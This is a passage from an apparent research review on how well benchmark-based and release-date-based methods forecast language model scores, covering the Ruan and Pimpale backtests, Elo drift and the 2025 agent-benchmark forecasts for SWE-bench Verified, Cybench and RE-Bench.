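The charts label the updated figure only as a test error, so it may be an average over old and new models, which would understate any increase in error on the new ones. If the GSM8K figures pool the 30 older test models with all 20 new ones, the error on the new ones alone was about 7 points with direct answers and about 9 with either kind of written reasoning. If they cover only the new models, the errors are those in the table. Either way, the formulas did only somewhat worse on GSM8K than before.

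The published figures also don't show whether the new models tended to score above or below their predictions. In one related experiment, Ruan and colleagues used the weaker 80% of the available models to predict how the stronger ones would score on AgentBench, a set of tasks in which a model takes a series of actions. The formula somewhat underestimated the stronger models.

### The miss on GSM8K without written reasoning

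Ruan and colleagues single out one of the seven results as weak, calling the predictions for GSM8K with direct answers "a bit off", though still in line with the general trend. The error of 5 points was the smallest in the table, but it was large relative to the low scores on this version. It was also nearly double the earlier error of 2.7 points, the biggest relative increase on any task.

The formula was based on little information. It predicts a score of only 6% for Llama-2-7B, which was at the edge of the fit, so nearly all the models used to fit it were in the flat part of the curve. GSM8K was the target and could not also be an input, and none of the seven remaining benchmarks was a dedicated mathematics test. If the developers of the summer's models had put more mathematics into their training data, their models could have improved on GSM8K without a matching rise in the input scores.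 Ruan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit the history of the MATH benchmark, where Google's Minerva gained so much from training on mathematical text.

The predictions were more accurate with chain-of-thought. Models near the edge of the fit already had some success on this version, with a predicted 17% for Llama-2-7B, so the data better constrained where the curve would rise.

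### How much the arithmetic results prove

The error on both arithmetic tasks fell when the new models were added to the test, probably because of a ceiling effect. The subtraction formula reaches 50% at a Llama-2-equivalent compute of 4.2 × 10²², half that of Llama-2-7B, and exceeds 99.9% for Llama-2-70B. It therefore predicts a nearly perfect score for a strong new model. That prediction was likely to be right, but few people would have doubted it by the summer of 2024.

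The same formula is sensitive to small changes in benchmark scores when its prediction is near 50%. Written in terms of those scores, it has coefficients of 34.27 on XWinograd and 20.39 on HumanEval, several times larger than any in the word-unscrambling formula. One extra percentage point on XWinograd adds 0.34 to the logit, which raises a prediction of 50% to 58%. Three extra points raise it to 74%. In the word-unscrambling formula, three extra points on HellaSwag, the most influential input, raise a prediction of 50% to only 54%.

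Llama-2-7B's published scores, including 75.5% on XWinograd, give a predicted subtraction score of 80%. Lowering the XWinograd score to 72.5% and leaving everything else unchanged reduces the prediction to 58%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos estimate that scores vary by 1 to 3 points between runs, which suggests that rerunning one input test could shift the prediction by 20 points. Llama-2-70B is so far up the curve that the same change would make no visible difference to its prediction.

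These large coefficients come from the third component. In the subtraction formula, its coefficient is 39.55, compared with 5.98 for the first component and 8.74 for the second. Models differ little on the third component, so it takes a large multiplier to turn those small differences into the gap between failing at subtraction and mastering it. The multiplier amplifies noise by the same factor, but dropping the component raises the error to 60 points.

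Some of the coefficients make little sense as descriptions of skill. A higher score on Winogrande, a set of English pronoun problems, lowers the predicted subtraction score, while a higher score on the multilingual XWinograd raises it. Scores on the benchmarks are so closely correlated that a regression on a few dozen models cannot separate their effects. This does not harm predictions for new models that show the same correlations, but it would make them less accurate if a developer improved one of the two scores without the other.

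### The comparison with compute

After the update, predicting from compute alone gave errors 1.8 to 3.5 times as large as predicting from the components did. The gap was widest for two-digit multiplication, where the error was 35 points using compute alone and 10 using the components.

The two methods were tested on slightly different sets of models. Charts based on compute must leave out models whose developers published too little to calculate it, and their legends omit the Qwen2 and Jamba families. Qwen2 is also missing from the legends of the four BIG-Bench charts, so it seems to have been included only in the GSM8K results. Still, a few extra models seem unlikely to explain differences this large.

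The larger difference is in the information each method uses. The components draw on seven or eight tests of the finished model, whereas a developer can work out the planned compute before training begins. Direct measurements of a model should predict its performance better than the amount of compute used to train it.

In the older tests, Ruan and colleagues varied the cutoff so that the test set shrank from 60% of the models to 5%. The three components gave lower overall errors than compute on most tasks, but compute did better overall on the Persian questions. Compute alone also gave reasonable predictions of the average score across the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which they attribute to averaging removing noise. David Owen had found a few months earlier that average scores are easier to predict than scores on individual tasks.

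### How strict the preregistration was

The formulas that Ruan and colleagues tested in September differed slightly from those they had published in May. According to their list of revisions, they fixed a small error and switched from natural to base-10 logarithms in July. These changes barely affect the predictions. For word unscrambling, the May and July versions both predict 44% for Llama-2-70B. The formula for GSM8K with direct answers changed most, but its prediction at ten times Llama-2-70B's equivalent compute moved only from 39% to 38%.

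A few of the "new" models appear to be slightly older than the formulas. The paper cited for AI21 Labs' Jamba dates from March 2024, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 dates from early May. Neither model was used in the fit, so both remain a fair holdout. But Ruan and colleagues could have known the models' results when they settled on their method, so a strict count of preregistered forecasts would exclude them. Llama 3.1 405B doesn't have this problem, because Meta released it in July.

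More importantly, four of the eleven formulas went untested on new models. Two of them predict scores on BIG-Bench Hard. The other two predict scores on the agent benchmarks AgentBench and AgentBoard, and are the only formulas meant for chatbots rather than base models. They had done well in the original holdout, with errors of 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6 on AgentBoard. But that holdout covered only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard, so results on new models would have added a good deal of evidence.

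Ruan and colleagues also report results for three benchmarks under a heading about preregistered predictions, but they fitted these formulas after May. The benchmarks are GPQA (graduate-level science), the hardest level of MATH, and BIG-Bench Hard, all taken from a newer public leaderboard. The preregistered list has no formula for GPQA or MATH, and its two formulas for BIG-Bench Hard both differ from the later one. The errors were 2.9 points on GPQA, 4.7 on MATH and 3.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 4.8, 11.4 and 16.4 for predictions from compute. These results are a useful test on models held out by compute, but the researchers could see the new models' scores when they chose the benchmarks and the cutoffs.

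The cutoffs printed for these three fits are probably wrong as well. According to the text, harder benchmarks required a higher cutoff than usual so that the fit would include enough models with scores above chance. But the printed values are 16.8, 25.2 and 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, all well below the usual 84 × 10²¹. The exponent is most likely wrong, since with 10²² in place of 10²¹ the cutoffs would be exactly two, three and one times the usual value.

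### Why the result does not carry over to reasoning models

The summer's test supports the fairly specific claim that, among open base models, the relation between scores on standard benchmarks and on a handful of other tasks stayed roughly the same for four months. The formulas took each new model's standard benchmark scores as given, so they could have been just as accurate if Llama 3.1 405B had been far more capable than anyone expected.

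The test ended eleven days before the release of o1-preview, so it included no reasoning models. It also excluded the best commercial systems of the time, because it covered only base models and the developers of those systems don't release base versions. Ruan and colleagues note that they studied simple prompting and leave to future work further training and heavier computation at answer time, both of which reasoning models rely on.

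The GSM8K results of Ruan and colleagues give a reason to expect poor predictions for reasoning models. Chain-of-thought changed the slope of the relation from 1.09 to 2.04, so the gap between the curves with and without it at first widened as models improved. They could predict scores with chain-of-thought because they had tested dozens of weaker models with it and fitted a separate curve. In September 2024, nobody had a set of weaker reasoning models to fit.

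The formulas' predictions also have a ceiling, because the inputs are plain percentages that cannot exceed 100%. With perfect scores on all seven input benchmarks, the AgentBench formula predicts only 62% and the AgentBoard formula 59%. GPT-4 already scored 86% on MMLU, 95% on HellaSwag and at least 87% on HumanEval, which left little room for better input scores to raise a prediction. The formulas would therefore have underestimated a much better agent. Harder input benchmarks would fix this, but they would require a new fit.

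The last listed revision contains the September results, and there seems to be no later published test of the same formulas. Other researchers have used parts of the method. Pimpale and colleagues backtested the first principal component by release date, and later work on filling in missing scores, such as Zeng and Papailiopoulos's, did include reasoning models.

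## Which predictors did best in backtests ordered by release date?

The formulas tested in the summer of 2024 needed a new model's scores on other benchmarks. Someone forecasting months ahead has only a release date and perhaps a guess at how much compute developers will use. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways to predict a benchmark score from these inputs. The best method forecast a capability score from the release date, then converted it into a benchmark score. Its error was about 8 percentage points on frontier models, the best available when they were released. But the models it was tested on came out soon after those used to fit it, and the test included no reasoning models.

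### Six routes to a benchmark score

Pimpale and colleagues used data on 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that ran the same six benchmarks on models whose weights anyone can download. They split the models into the four date-ordered groups described earlier. The two one-step routes start from either release date or training compute. The four two-step routes start from the same inputs but go through a capability score, which is either the first principal component of the model's results on the other benchmarks or its Elo rating from Chatbot Arena.

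A two-step method predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date, then its benchmark score from that rating. Suppose the best Elo rating rises from 1,180 in January to 1,240 in July. A straight line through those points reaches 1,300 the following January. If models rated 1,200 score 30% on a benchmark and models rated 1,250 score 40%, a logistic curve through those two scores gives 51% at a rating of 1,300.

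Pimpale and colleagues first tested only the last step, using each new model's actual capability score, compute or release date. The errors are root-mean-square errors on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

| Known about the new model | Error |
|---|---|
| First principal component | 0.068 |
| Chatbot Arena Elo | 0.080 |
| Training compute | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

The two measurements of the finished model, the principal component and Elo, gave the smallest errors. The principal component has an advantage over Elo because it summarises tests much like the target, while Elo reflects what people preferred in conversation. Predictions from compute had an error of about 10 points, between the 6 points Owen found for an average over many tasks and the 18 points for single tasks.

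They then ran the complete routes on frontier models, where the forecaster doesn't know the capability score and must predict it too:

| Route to the benchmark score | Error |
|---|---|
| Date, then principal component | 0.082 |
| Date, then Elo | 0.095 |
| Compute, then principal component | 0.105 |
| Compute alone | 0.119 |
| Date alone | 0.125 |
| Compute, then Elo | 0.197 |

Release date is the worst predictor in the first table, yet both of the best routes in the second table start from it.

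### Why release date suits the frontier

Meta released Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B on the same day, so any formula based only on release date must predict the same score for both. If one scores 45% on a test and the other 70%, the best single prediction is 57.5%, which is off by 12.5 points for each. Developers often release small, cheap models alongside their largest ones, so this problem is common.

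A frontier forecast needs only the best model of each period. This removes most of the variation in model size and leaves the rate at which the top score rises. Release date also reflects improvements in data and training methods, which a compute figure leaves out. In the backtest, predicting from date alone gave a smaller error on frontier models than on all models (12.5 points versus 14.6), while predicting from compute alone gave a larger one (11.9 versus 10.2).

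Predicting a capability score first, and then the benchmark score from it, probably helps because it splits the problem into two easier ones. Fitting one benchmark's scores directly against date means estimating both the pace of progress and the shape of the S-curve from a handful of record-setting scores. The capability score averages over several tests, so it gives a steadier estimate of the pace. Forecasters can then fit the S-curve using both small and large models.

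The two tables also allow a rough estimate of how much error each step adds. If the errors of the two steps are independent, and ignoring that the tables cover different sets of models, forecasting the principal component from date added about √(8.2² − 6.8²), or 4.6 points, compared with 5.1 points for forecasting Elo from date and 18 points for forecasting Elo from compute. These approximate figures suggest that forecasting capability a few months ahead from date added less error than converting capability into a score. Compute may have predicted Elo poorly because the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot greatly affects voters' preferences but uses little compute.

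*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is a more recent test of how well release date describes single models. Using a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026, Zhu predicted scores on four benchmarks of professional and multi-step work for 96 model configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort. The scores were standardised, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. Predictions from release timing and scale had an error of 0.741, compared with 0.474 for predictions from the mean of the other benchmarks. Replacing that mean with three separate capability scores lowered the error only to 0.433, and with methods based on decision trees the three scores did worse than the mean. Zhu chose the holdout models at random, which makes this test easier than a backtest, but the results support the order in the first table above.

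Compute has also become harder to use as an input. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined public records for 62 selected systems up to August 2026. Training compute was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed system released in 2026, while all 35 open-weight systems had a figure. A forecaster could therefore fit a compute curve to open models but could not place the newest closed models on it. Compute may still help estimate an upper limit. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, capability boundaries fitted to older models had a coverage error below 2% on later models for four of six tasks.

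### What an error of eight points means

On a benchmark where models score near 50%, an 8-point error is fairly small in terms of capability. If a forecaster predicts 50% and the model scores 58%, the error is 0.32 on the logit scale. With a slope of 1, that is about a third of a capability unit on Ho and colleagues' scale.

The same 8-point error is a much larger mistake near the ceiling. A model predicted to score 90% that actually scores 98% is 1.7 units more capable than expected, and it fails on one question in fifty instead of one in ten. If it scores 82%, it is 0.7 units less capable than expected. An 8-point error at this level therefore suggests a serious misjudgement of the model or a fault in the test.

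An average over six benchmarks can hide this difference, since a method may have a low overall error partly because some of the tests leave little room for scores to move. This happens near the floor as well as the ceiling. On a very hard test, every model scores close to zero, so scores are easy to predict until a model starts to succeed.

### How firm the ranking is

Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that the backtest contains few frontier models. If errors are independent and roughly normal, the standard error of an RMSE based on n models is about 1/√(2n) of the RMSE. For ten models this is 22%, so chance alone could turn 0.082 into 0.100. Each model is scored on several benchmarks, but a model that scores above its forecast on one tends to do so on others, so the extra scores add less information than independent scores would. The backtest cannot establish that the principal component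 is a better intermediate step than Elo for frontier forecasts. It gives somewhat better evidence against the route from compute to Elo, which had more than twice the error of the best route.

The "frontier" record-setters here were also only the best open models of their time, because the leaderboard covers models with public weights. It excludes the most capable closed models, such as GPT-4o.

At least one score in the data looks wrong. The appendix gives Qwen2.5-72B a score of 0.01 on MATH, while the older Qwen2-72B has 0.38. A newer model from the same developer is unlikely to have lost nearly all its mathematical ability, so the leaderboard more likely made a mistake in testing the model or reading its answers. The last three groups together have about 28 test models and roughly 170 scores, so a single miss of 38 points would add about 0.0008 to the mean squared error, nearly a fifth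 of the total underlying the best figure in the first table. Such a score would have even more influence in a test on only a few frontier models.

The short windows are a bigger problem for anyone forecasting a year ahead. Some lasted only two months, and a trend with the wrong slope can stay close to the truth for that long. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into an index. The frontier on that index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A forecaster who assumed 6 when the true pace was 14 would be 1.3 points too low after two months but 8 points too low after a year.

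None of the 38 models is a reasoning model, and the newest were released in September 2024. The backtest therefore ends just as the shift to reasoning models begins, which is the change most likely to break a trend based on release date. Its error tables give only RMSE, which hides the direction of errors, so they don't show whether progress had already started to outpace the fits in mid-2024.

### Elo ratings as a moving scale

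The difference between two Elo ratings determines the expected result when the models meet:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the first model's rating minus the second's, and a tie counts as half a win. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%. Adding 50 points to every rating doesn't change the expected scores, but it would distort a forecast that combined ratings from before and after the shift.

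*CHARM* (2025), a study of how to correct automatic graders using Arena ratings, compared two snapshots of the leaderboard and reported that one model's rating had risen by 43 points and another's by 62, although neither model was new. The gap between them changed by only 19 points, which would move a model's expected score against an otherwise equal model from 50% to about 53%. A forecaster who mixed the snapshots would mistake most of the rise for progress. Taking every rating from one snapshot avoids the shift, but if the snapshot is from after the cutoff date, the ratings include votes a forecaster could not have seen.

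Voters' rising standards could be another source of drift. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The votes were cast from May 2023 to August 2024, which overlaps with the period of the 38-model backtest. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. But among 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend.

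This mostly supports using Elo as a predictor, because the ratings depend on comparisons. But if a leaderboard counts "both are bad" votes as ties, a rise in those votes can still shrink the rating gaps between models. Suppose the stronger model wins 70% of decisive votes and 15% of all votes are ordinary ties. If "both are bad" rises from 15.5% to 23.3% of votes, as it did on average in the fourteen pairs that voters saw often in both years, the calculated gap shrinks from 99 Elo points to 88. For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, a gap of roughly 220 points.

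The Arena also retires models, and the kinds of questions it attracts change over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated both changes together and found that the rankings became unreliable. A model retired before the questions moved towards its strengths would probably be rated too low. The effect should be small over a few months and larger over the longer periods that forecasters care about.

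### Looking up to a year ahead

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted four capability measures from release date, over longer forecast periods. It did not go on to predict scores on individual benchmarks. The measures were Epoch's own index, a mathematics index, an index based on the machine-learning coding test WeirdML V2, and the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

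Epoch AI tested the curves with an expanding window. It fitted each curve to the earliest data, recorded the errors on later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It averaged the errors over the next release and over the following 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had decided in advance to use six months as the main horizon. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

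On three of the four measures, a pair of straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several other accelerating curves were almost as accurate. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit best. That test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and it has just a year of data from before reasoning models.

Epoch AI designed this test to find out whether progress had accelerated, and it is better suited to that than to measuring how well a forecaster could have done. For Epoch's index, the first cutoff was June 2024, three months before o1-preview. Nobody then could have fitted a separate line to reasoning models or known that one would be useful. Even later, a forecaster would have had to guess how many of the coming frontier models would be reasoning models. The single straight line requires no knowledge of reasoning models and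 was the obvious choice in mid-2024, but it did worse on three of the four measures.

The starting date of the data also matters. Ho and colleagues normally fitted their capability trend to data from 2023 onwards. When they added about 100 earlier benchmark results, their forecast for the next three years fell from 4.5 capability units to 3.8. Both versions would have underestimated progress in the most recent year, and the version with the older data would have missed by more.

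### Reasoning models in date-ordered tests

Using a few of the new model's own scores avoids having to guess the pace of progress, but the first reasoning models were still harder to predict than other models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested predictions of each model's scores based on older models and a few of its own scores. Their first eight target models came out between January and April 2025. With five known scores, the median error ranged from 5.0 to 7.5 points for the five models with a reasoning mode (DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 Beta, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and QwQ-32B) and from 3.3 to 4.4 points for the three without one (GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1). The models without a reasoning mode mostly came out later, so their predictions could use data from more older models, which may explain part of the gap. But GPT-4.5 came out before QwQ-32B and still had a lower error.

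*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a longer series of backtests with a different predictor. A new model and an older model answer questions that the best models of the previous half-year could already answer. A language model from that half-year then reads their correct answers in pairs, one from each model, and judges which shows more capability. The researchers convert these judgements into a capability estimate and compare it with the new model's results on harder questions. The prediction is conditional because it requires the new model's answers.

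Each half-year had eight target models. The table gives root-mean-square errors, converted from the published mean squared errors. They are in capability units, on a different scale from that of Ho and colleagues. The simple rule assigns every new model the average capability of the older ones.

| Target period | Maths, judged answers | Maths, simple rule | Science, judged answers | Science, simple rule |
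|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 0.33 | 1.28 |
| Late 2024 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Early 2025 | 1.99 | 1.85 | 0.81 | 1.08 |
| Late 2025 | 0.52 | 1.49 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Early 2026 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The method's largest error was in mathematics in early 2025, when five of the eight targets were reasoning models. It underestimated these five by 2.1 to 3.0 units, while its typical error for the other three was about 0.5. Hiding the chains of reasoning from the judge reduced the typical error for the five from 2.5 units to 1.8, so the unfamiliar length of the answers accounted for only part of the error. A cruder method, which relied on surface features such as the length and style of an answer, did much worse in the same period, with a typical error of 24 units in mathematics and 6 in science.

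By late 2025, the older models used for the fit included reasoning models, and the judge's error in mathematics fell to 0.52. The method also did well on coding and cybersecurity, with errors between 0.3 and 0.6 in late 2025 and early 2026. But those tests began too late to cover the arrival of reasoning models.

The same researchers also tested longer gaps between old and new models. For science questions in early 2026, the error was 0.50 when the fit used models from the previous half-year, 0.69 when it used models from early 2025, and 3.2 when it used models from 2023. The judge came from the same period as the older models, so the last figure may partly reflect a weak judge. In a separate check, the researchers kept the models used for fitting the same and predicted models released before and after them. Errors were about twice as large for models two half-years away as for those one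 half-year away, and were similar in both directions. This suggests the method has trouble with models unlike those used to fit it, whether they are stronger or weaker.

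## How close were the February 2025 forecasts for agent benchmarks?

After their backtest, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores over time for models that did not exist yet. They preregistered these forecasts by publishing them in February 2025.

The forecasts covered three benchmarks for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software bugs to fix. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and each task requires the agent to find and exploit a weakness in a program. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a training script run faster. A score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches a human expert's solution, so an agent can score above 1.

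Pimpale and colleagues predicted Chatbot Arena Elo from release date and then benchmark score from Elo, the second-best method in the backtest. They made separate forecasts for two levels of elicitation. In the simple setup, a basic agent program gives the model at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task. The strong-elicitation forecasts extrapolate the best publicly reported scores, regardless of the tools and techniques used to achieve them. RE-Bench had no public results with strong elicitation, so they made only one forecast for it.

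| Forecast for January 2026 | Predicted | Closest result | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, strong elicitation | 87% | 80.9% | −6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, simple setup | 54% | 74% to 78% | about +20 to +24 |
| Cybench, strong elicitation | 66% | 82% | +16 |
| Cybench, simple setup | 55% | No comparable result | At most +27 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.04 or 1.13, best of 16 attempts | No fair comparison |

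The strong-elicitation outcomes come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which collected the best scores at the end of 2025 to grade the forecasts in a separate survey. The errors are not independent, because all the forecasts rest on one Elo trend and all the outcomes come from the same few companies' models.

### SWE-bench Verified: too high, then about right

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, had the best score at the end of 2025. The forecast of 87% was about 6 points too high, or 0.46 on the logit scale. The comparison table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) lists 80.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 76.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, each with a single attempt per problem.

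Other forecasts were also too high. In the survey that Epoch AI graded, the median forecast from 421 people was 88%. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

Human forecasters may have overshot partly because they started from a misleading score. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a score of 71.7% for its unreleased model o3, and *AI 2027* started from 72%. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, refused to count the o3 score because it came from the best of five attempts, and a programmer fixing a real bug doesn't have the hidden tests needed to choose the best one. Under their rules, the record at the end of 2024 was 62%.

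Pimpale and colleagues also predicted that the best score would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. In early February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was no real improvement on its predecessor. It scored 80.8%, or 81.4% with a modified prompt, according to Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*. In April, Anthropic published a system card (a document describing a model's tests and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9%. The number of unsolved problems had fallen from about 96 to about 30 in two months.

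| Target | Central forecast | First known result at that level | Inside the 95% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 90% | March 2026 | April 2026 | Yes |
| Cybench, 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 at the latest | At the early edge, or just before it |
| RE-Bench, score of 1 | December 2026 | November 2025, best of 16 attempts | No fair comparison |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was thus only about a month early. One could object that the April release was not a normal one, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. One could also argue for 24 February, since *Claude Mythos Preview*, a page in an online summary of the system card, notes that an early version was in use inside the company from that date. Both dates fall inside the interval, but the interval was almost two years wide. The forecast would have passed this test even if scores had stayed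 at 81% until the summer of 2027.

The date was also accurate partly by luck. Pimpale and colleagues expected a smooth rise from 87% in January to 90% in March, which would have reached roughly 91% in early April at the same pace. The actual record was 6 points below this curve in January, about 9 points below it in March, and 3 points above it in April. A smooth curve can't be used to predict the month of a large jump, and this jump happened to come close to the central date.

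### The simple setup stopped being a handicap

The simple-setup forecast for the same benchmark was much too low. It was 54% for January 2026, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 63.7% without the custom agent program Anthropic had used for earlier models.

The best comparison for January 2026 is Claude Opus 4.5 running in a small, general-purpose agent. One such program is mini-SWE-agent, which the maintainers of SWE-bench run on every model for their "Bash Only" leaderboard. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, values those runs because the results don't come from the companies selling the models. Scores for several agent programs on SWE-bench Verified appear in Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*:

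| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.4 | 74.6 | 76.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.4 | 70.6 | 74.2 |

The signed error is +24 points, or 1.1 on the logit scale, with 77.8% as the outcome. *AI in 2025*, a review of the year, gives 74% for both Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which would make the error +20 points, but it doesn't describe the setup.

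These runs differ from the setup that Pimpale and colleagues used, mainly because that setup had a limit of 50 messages. An agent that reads files, edits them and reruns tests one command at a time can easily need more than that, so a strict repeat would probably produce a lower score, though a drop of 20 points seems unlikely. Even GLM-4.7, an open model from China, scored 16 points above the forecast for the best model.

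The separate forecasts implied that strong elicitation would add 33 points in January 2026 (87 minus 54). The actual difference between the top scores was about 3 points, or 7 with the lower figure. Elaborate agent programs had helped earlier models plan, recover from mistakes and choose between possible fixes. Developers have since trained models to do much of this themselves, probably in large part through reinforcement learning on similar tasks. A forecaster who extrapolated the two kinds of setup separately was assuming that the gap between them would persist.

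Elicitation can still change a score after a model's release. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the agent program, test environments and token limits for its own runs of the benchmark, then retested key models. The same models performed significantly better, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. A forecast scored against Epoch AI's figures would therefore have had a different signed error before and after 12 February. The effect also varies by model. In the table above, the choice of agent program changed Sonnet 4.5's score by almost 8 points and Opus 4.5's by about 1.

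### Cybench: too low

On Cybench, the strong forecast was 66% and the outcome was 82%. The forecast was 16 points too low, or about six of the 40 tasks. On the logit scale, this error is almost twice as large as the one on SWE-bench Verified (0.85 versus 0.46), where the forecast was too high. No reported score clearly corresponds to the simple-setup forecast of 55%. A simple setup should not beat the best reported score, so that forecast was at most 27 points too low.

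The survey's median forecast was also too low, at 62%. Based on the reasons some respondents gave, Epoch AI suspected that respondents had failed to extrapolate the existing trend and had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability. Binksmith and colleagues add that the survey understated the current record, giving it as 35% when the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for o1.

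These explanations are not sufficient. Pimpale and colleagues did extrapolate a trend, and their formula did not depend on what companies would publish, yet their forecast was only 4 points better. Either the trend must have changed, or the relation they assumed between Elo and performance on hacking tasks was wrong from the start. Voters on Chatbot Arena mostly judge conversations, so a model that became much better at breaking into programs might gain little in their ratings.

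The predicted date was also too late. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 90% in December 2026, with an interval starting in April 2026. Mythos Preview solved every task it was given at the first attempt, according to Section 3 of the online summary of its system card. If Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed 90% in February, that was just before the interval began.

Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks, for technical reasons, and Mythos Preview solved all 35. If it had failed the other five, it would have scored 87.5% on the full benchmark, so it would have needed to solve just one of them to reach 90%. That seems very likely, but the date when scores cross a threshold on a 40-task benchmark can depend on a single task.

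### RE-Bench: one score, many attempts

The RE-Bench forecast looks like another large miss. Pimpale and colleagues predicted a score of 0.73 for January 2026 and expected a score of 1 around December 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already passed 1 in November 2025. Epoch AI gives its score as 1.13, while Google DeepMind later gave 1.04, so the January forecast was nominally too low by 0.40 or 0.31.

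The outcome depends heavily on how Google ran the test, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes. Google left out two of the seven problems because they required internet access. On each of the others, it gave the model 24 attempts of up to two hours each. It then repeatedly drew samples of 16 attempts and took the best score from each. This estimates what the model would achieve with 32 hours of total working time and a reliable way of picking its best attempt. On one problem, where the agent cannot see its own score, Google averaged the attempts instead of taking the best.

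Taking the best of 16 attempts can raise a score a lot when a model succeeds only some of the time. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists results from METR's own runs, marked as pass or fail. Gemini 3 Pro passed 35% of them. If every attempt had an independent 35% chance, at least one of 16 would pass 99.9% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and some problems are harder than others, but the calculation shows how an unreliable agent can get an excellent best-of-16 score.

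Earlier results also depended on the setup. At the end of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.61 with 128 attempts of half an hour each. A forecast of 0.73 for that setup would have implied very slow progress over the next year, and the survey respondents, who were told about this result, had a median forecast of 1.1. Much of the gap between 0.73 and 1.1 may therefore reflect different setups rather than different views about AI. *RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., 2025), which introduced the benchmark, found that the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours per problem, but half as high when both had 32 hours.

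Large gains on a few problems can also raise the average. Gemini 3 Pro performed about as well as Google's previous models on most problems but scored roughly twice as high on two. With only five problems, an extra 1.0 on one adds 0.2 to the average. Although the model's average was above 1, Google DeepMind placed it well below its warning level for automating AI research.

The RE-Bench forecast was probably too low. Epoch AI's figure of 1.13 may understate the best performance available at the end of 2025, because Google tested only its own models, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 62% of METR's runs, far more than Gemini 3 Pro. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was passing 97%. The size of the forecast's error is unknown, because METR's pass mark is not a score of 1 and nobody seems to have published a run of a late-2025 model under the conditions of the original forecast.

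### Did computation at answer time make the forecasts too low?

Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they ignored extra computation at answer time, which can raise scores without raising the predictors as much. The forecasts were too low for Cybench and probably for RE-Bench. They were also too low for SWE-bench Verified with a simple setup, but not with strong elicitation, at least until April 2026.

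It is harder to say whether answer-time computation caused the errors. The models that beat the forecasts were reasoning models, so longer answers and more reinforcement learning arrived together. Comparing one model with itself at different settings helps to separate the two. Anthropic lets users choose how much effort Claude Opus 4.5 spends on each task. At medium effort, it equalled Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, and at high effort it did 4.3 points better, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*. Sonnet 4.5 scored about 77%. Reducing the effort thus costs Opus 4.5 a few points, while the simple-setup forecast was wrong by more than 20. (Medium effort still includes a good deal of reasoning, so this comparison doesn't measure the full effect.)

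The evidence from cybersecurity is similar. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own hacking tasks with and without Deep Think, a mode that uses far more computation on each answer. The extra computation did not make the model more capable, and Deep Think did considerably worse once Google accounted for the cost. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on Cybench with extended thinking turned off, although the model could still use a separate tool to reason between steps.

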